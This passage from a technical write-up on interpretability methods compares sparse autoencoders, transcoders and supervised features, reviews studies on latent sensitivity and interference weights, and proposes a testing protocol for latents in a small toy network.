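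Guo and colleagues tested two ways of predicting how ablating a latent changes the output, using four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activation, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 91 to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. A linear fit between the latent's activation and the output was correct for only 17 to 35% of them. That is worse than guessing, probably because the fit used only the last position in each prompt and so predicted no change for latents that fired only at earlier positions.

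Interventions on a small layer take seconds to run, so there is little need to predict their effects. The interventions should cover many base inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

### Tests against supervised features

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues compared autoencoder latents with supervised features built from labels. They used the name-completion task described earlier, with GPT-2 small, and labelled each prompt with the name the model should predict, the repeated name and the order of the two. To get the feature for each label, they averaged the activations on all prompts with that label and subtracted the average over all prompts.

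To change the predicted name from Mary to Alice, they subtracted the Mary feature from the activation and added the Alice feature. They compared the result with a more drastic intervention, which replaced the activation with one from a prompt that differed only in that name. The model gave the same answer after both interventions more than 80% of the time.

Autoencoder latents did less well. When Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the task's own prompts, they could edit the order of the names by changing a few latents, but could edit the predicted name only slightly. With autoencoders trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect. Edits to the repeated name were hard to judge because leaving the activation alone often gave the same answer as replacing it. A high agreement score for these edits would therefore be weak evidence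 unless it was compared with the score for leaving the activation alone.

The researchers also found that an autoencoder can miss a variable the network uses. At one location, removing information about either the predicted name or the repeated name changed the model's preference by about the same amount. Yet the autoencoders learned many latents for individual predicted names and few for individual repeated names, whose features were slightly weaker. When the researchers weakened the features of the predicted names, latents for the repeated names began to appear. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the layer lacks the variable.

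### Learning a computation instead of its result

Supervised features depend on the labels that people choose. *Sparse Transformer* allows a more direct comparison, because the output of each of its neuron layers is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. The researchers trained an autoencoder on one layer's output. They also trained a transcoder, which has the same kind of sparse code but predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. Both used k = 8 and had 8,192 latents, the same as the number of neurons in the layer.

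The transcoder's normalised error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the autoencoder. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better with k = 4 and k = 16, and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

If the 8,192 directions were random in the layer's 256 dimensions, these cosines would average about 0.24, so both methods found real structure. But their averages, 0.709 and 0.465, correspond to angles of 45 and 62 degrees and are well below the cosine of 0.90 that Bal requires for recovery.

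The autoencoder's result is more surprising than the transcoder's, because the outputs were exact sparse sums and the autoencoder had the right number of latents and the right k. But it was trained without the inputs. In the example of the absolute-value function, an autoencoder trained on the outputs |x| needs only one latent to reconstruct every output exactly, and the sign of x cannot be recovered from |x|. A transcoder has to produce |x| from x, which one ReLU latent cannot do. It therefore needs two latents, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and these are the variables that the network computes.

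In the pentagon, too, features 1 and 3 together give the same activation as feature 2 alone at a lower strength. An autoencoder therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, but a transcoder can if the features are still separate in the layer's input.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. But a transcoder can also learn a computation that the network does not perform. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to reproduce the absolute value of each entry in a vector. They normally learned latents for the positive and negative parts of each entry. Olah then made one vector, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder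 learned a latent for that whole vector, although the absolute-value function does not treat it differently from any other. Using this one latent instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

Olah removed the memorised latent by also penalising differences in how the transcoder and the true function respond to small changes in the input. He describes the work as very preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to several later layers, replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. Transcoder latents should therefore be tested with the same interventions as autoencoder latents.

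### Latents that miss part of a variable

A latent may have the right effect whenever it fires and still fail to fire on many inputs that contain the variable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in language models. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activated it.

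Tian and colleagues tested latents from an autoencoder with about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B, and 1,347 of those tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poor generated passages did not explain the low sensitivity. In a blind comparison, people could not distinguish 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent from ones that did, compared with 83% for passages that had activated it. Most of the easily described latents did well, but the tests excluded latents that fired rarely or did not respond to shortened passages, and those may be less sensitive.

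Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, and it rose with L0. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found different trends when they paraphrased the original text and tested TopK latents in GPT-2 that fired on 0.5 to 5% of activations. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered their sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary width made almost no difference.

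The two studies need not conflict. Tian and colleagues got their clearest trends from JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own threshold, and from far wider dictionaries. In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent is active also depends on how it ranks against the others. Huang and colleagues found that as k grows, the scores just above and just below the cut-off move closer together, so a small change in wording can reverse their order. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out after 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

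This could easily happen on a small layer. Bal's k = 4 autoencoder used four latents on nearly every input, even though about one feature was present. Some of the extra latents probably had activations near the cut-off, so adding another feature to the input could displace them. Testing each feature alone, as Bal did, would not detect the problem.

### Does firing rarely make a latent more important?

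Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested how a latent's firing rate relates to its causal role in 20 autoencoders of four designs. They estimated each latent's effect on the model's predictions by multiplying its activation by the gradient, and counted the latent as causal if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

For TopK, the correlation between firing rate and causal status was 0.74, so latents that fired more often were more likely to be causal. For the other three designs it was negative, from −0.10 to −0.70. Across all 20 autoencoders it was 0.24, although Sarkar and Deka had predicted more than 0.70. Because its sign depends on the autoencoder's design, the correlation cannot be a general fact about the network's variables. Sarkar and Deka attribute the TopK result to its selection rule, which links how often a latent fires to how strongly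 it fires. Strong firing, in turn, raises their estimate.

Being causal in this sense is also weak evidence that a latent stands for a variable. In one autoencoder, 328 of 16,384 latents counted as causal, and 225 still did after Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained decoder with random directions. Almost any direction has some effect on the output, so the test has to check whether the effect is the one expected from the variable's role. Some frozen decoders in the earlier comparison also passed a causal editing test, which raises the same difficulty.

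### Large weights with little effect

Reading a latent's role from the weights that connect it to later layers, without interventions, can be misleading. In the pentagon, the toy network's output layer connects feature 1 to the output for feature 3 with a weight of about −0.81, which looks like a mechanism for suppressing feature 3. But when only feature 1 is present, that output would be zero even without this weight, and when both are present, the weight lowers an output that should be high. The weight exists because five directions have to share a plane.

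Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They calculated each token's direct effect on every possible next token. The strongest weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes the predictions worse, but other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so its effect is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

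They therefore measured what each weight does to the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01, far less than removing the same number of the smallest weights. Some large weights do matter, though. The strongest connections from a latent for Chinese text promoted the beginnings of Chinese characters, and these connections improved the predictions.

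Overlapping directions also limit how well an intervention can change one feature without affecting others, even with a perfect latent. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) finds in a numerical example that interventions on one feature are more accurate when the features overlap less. With Bal's 22 features in eight dimensions, the average squared cosine between two features is at least 0.083. Raising one feature by 1 therefore shifts the readouts of the others by at least 0.29 in root mean square, before the offsets and the ReLU. Since some side effects are unavoidable, an experimenter should calculate them and compare the results with them.

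### A protocol for an eight-dimensional layer

A network can compute the absolute values of four inputs, x₁ to x₄, with eight ReLU neurons. This network is a good example for trying out the whole procedure because the answer is known. Suppose each input is zero 80% of the time and otherwise takes any value between −1 and 1. We want to test the claim that latent 5 tracks the positive part of x₁ and that the output layer adds that part to the answer for x₁.

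1. Write down the claim, the thresholds and the results that would refute it before looking at any latents. Use one set of inputs to train the autoencoders, another to choose the latent and a third, of 10,000 inputs, for the final tests.

2. Train autoencoders with 16 latents at k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with ten seeds each. About 18% of inputs contain more than one nonzero value, so k = 1 will be too small for those, while k = 2 is enough for all but 3%. Train the same autoencoders on matched noise, on shuffled activations and on copies of the network with random weights.

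3. Test when the latent fires. About 1,000 of the 10,000 test inputs have a positive x₁. If the latent fires on 950 of these and on 180 of the other 9,000, it misses 5% and has a false-alarm rate of only 2%. Yet 16% of its firings are false alarms, so report all the counts. Give the misses separately for weak and strong values of x₁, and for inputs where other variables are present.

4. Change the network's input. Moving x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 should turn the latent on. Moving x₂, x₃ or x₄ while x₁ stays fixed should leave it unchanged. This separates x₁ from anything that merely tends to occur with it.

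5. Swap the latent's value between inputs, using 1,000 pairs in which x₁ has the same sign and 1,000 in which it has opposite signs. If x₁ is −0.4 in the base and 0.7 in the source, the answer for x₁ should become 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. The other three answers should not change. Also set the latent to zero and to several intermediate values, and check that the output follows in proportion.

6. Put the rivals through the same tests. These include the best single neuron, the direction that best predicts the positive part of x₁ in a linear fit, and the direction that the output layer reads for x₁. Add 1,000 sets of 16 random directions, and choose the best direction from each set in the same way as the latent.

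On this layer, the best neuron should do at least as well as the latent, because the neurons already hold the variables. If it does not, something is wrong with the tests. On a layer in superposition, the latent should do better than every neuron.

The report should give the results for every seed, including the failures, along with k, the number of latents, L0/d, explained variance and the range of scores for the random directions. Several outcomes would count against the claim:

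| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The latent is silent on most inputs with a positive x₁ | It does not track the variable, even if its direction matches (as with the inert latents in antipodal pairs) |
| It changes when only x₂ changes | It responds to a mixture of variables |
| Swaps between opposite signs give 0.7 instead of 1.1 | It holds the answer, not the positive part |
| Swaps have no effect on the answer | The output layer does not use this latent, or something else supplies the same information |
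| The best random directions score as well | The tests are no evidence for this latent |

To decide between the two explanations for a swap with no effect, the experimenter can replace everything in the layer that depends on x₁ at once, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the answer still does not change, the output layer does not use the variable. If it does change, the output layer uses the variable, but the latent is at best one of several parts of the layer that carry it.

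Results may also differ between seeds. Every autoencoder is trained on the same network, so a latent that passes in three runs out of ten can still track a real variable. In that case, the other seven runs show that the training method doesn't find the variable reliably, and the method will probably miss some variables in a layer where they are unknown.
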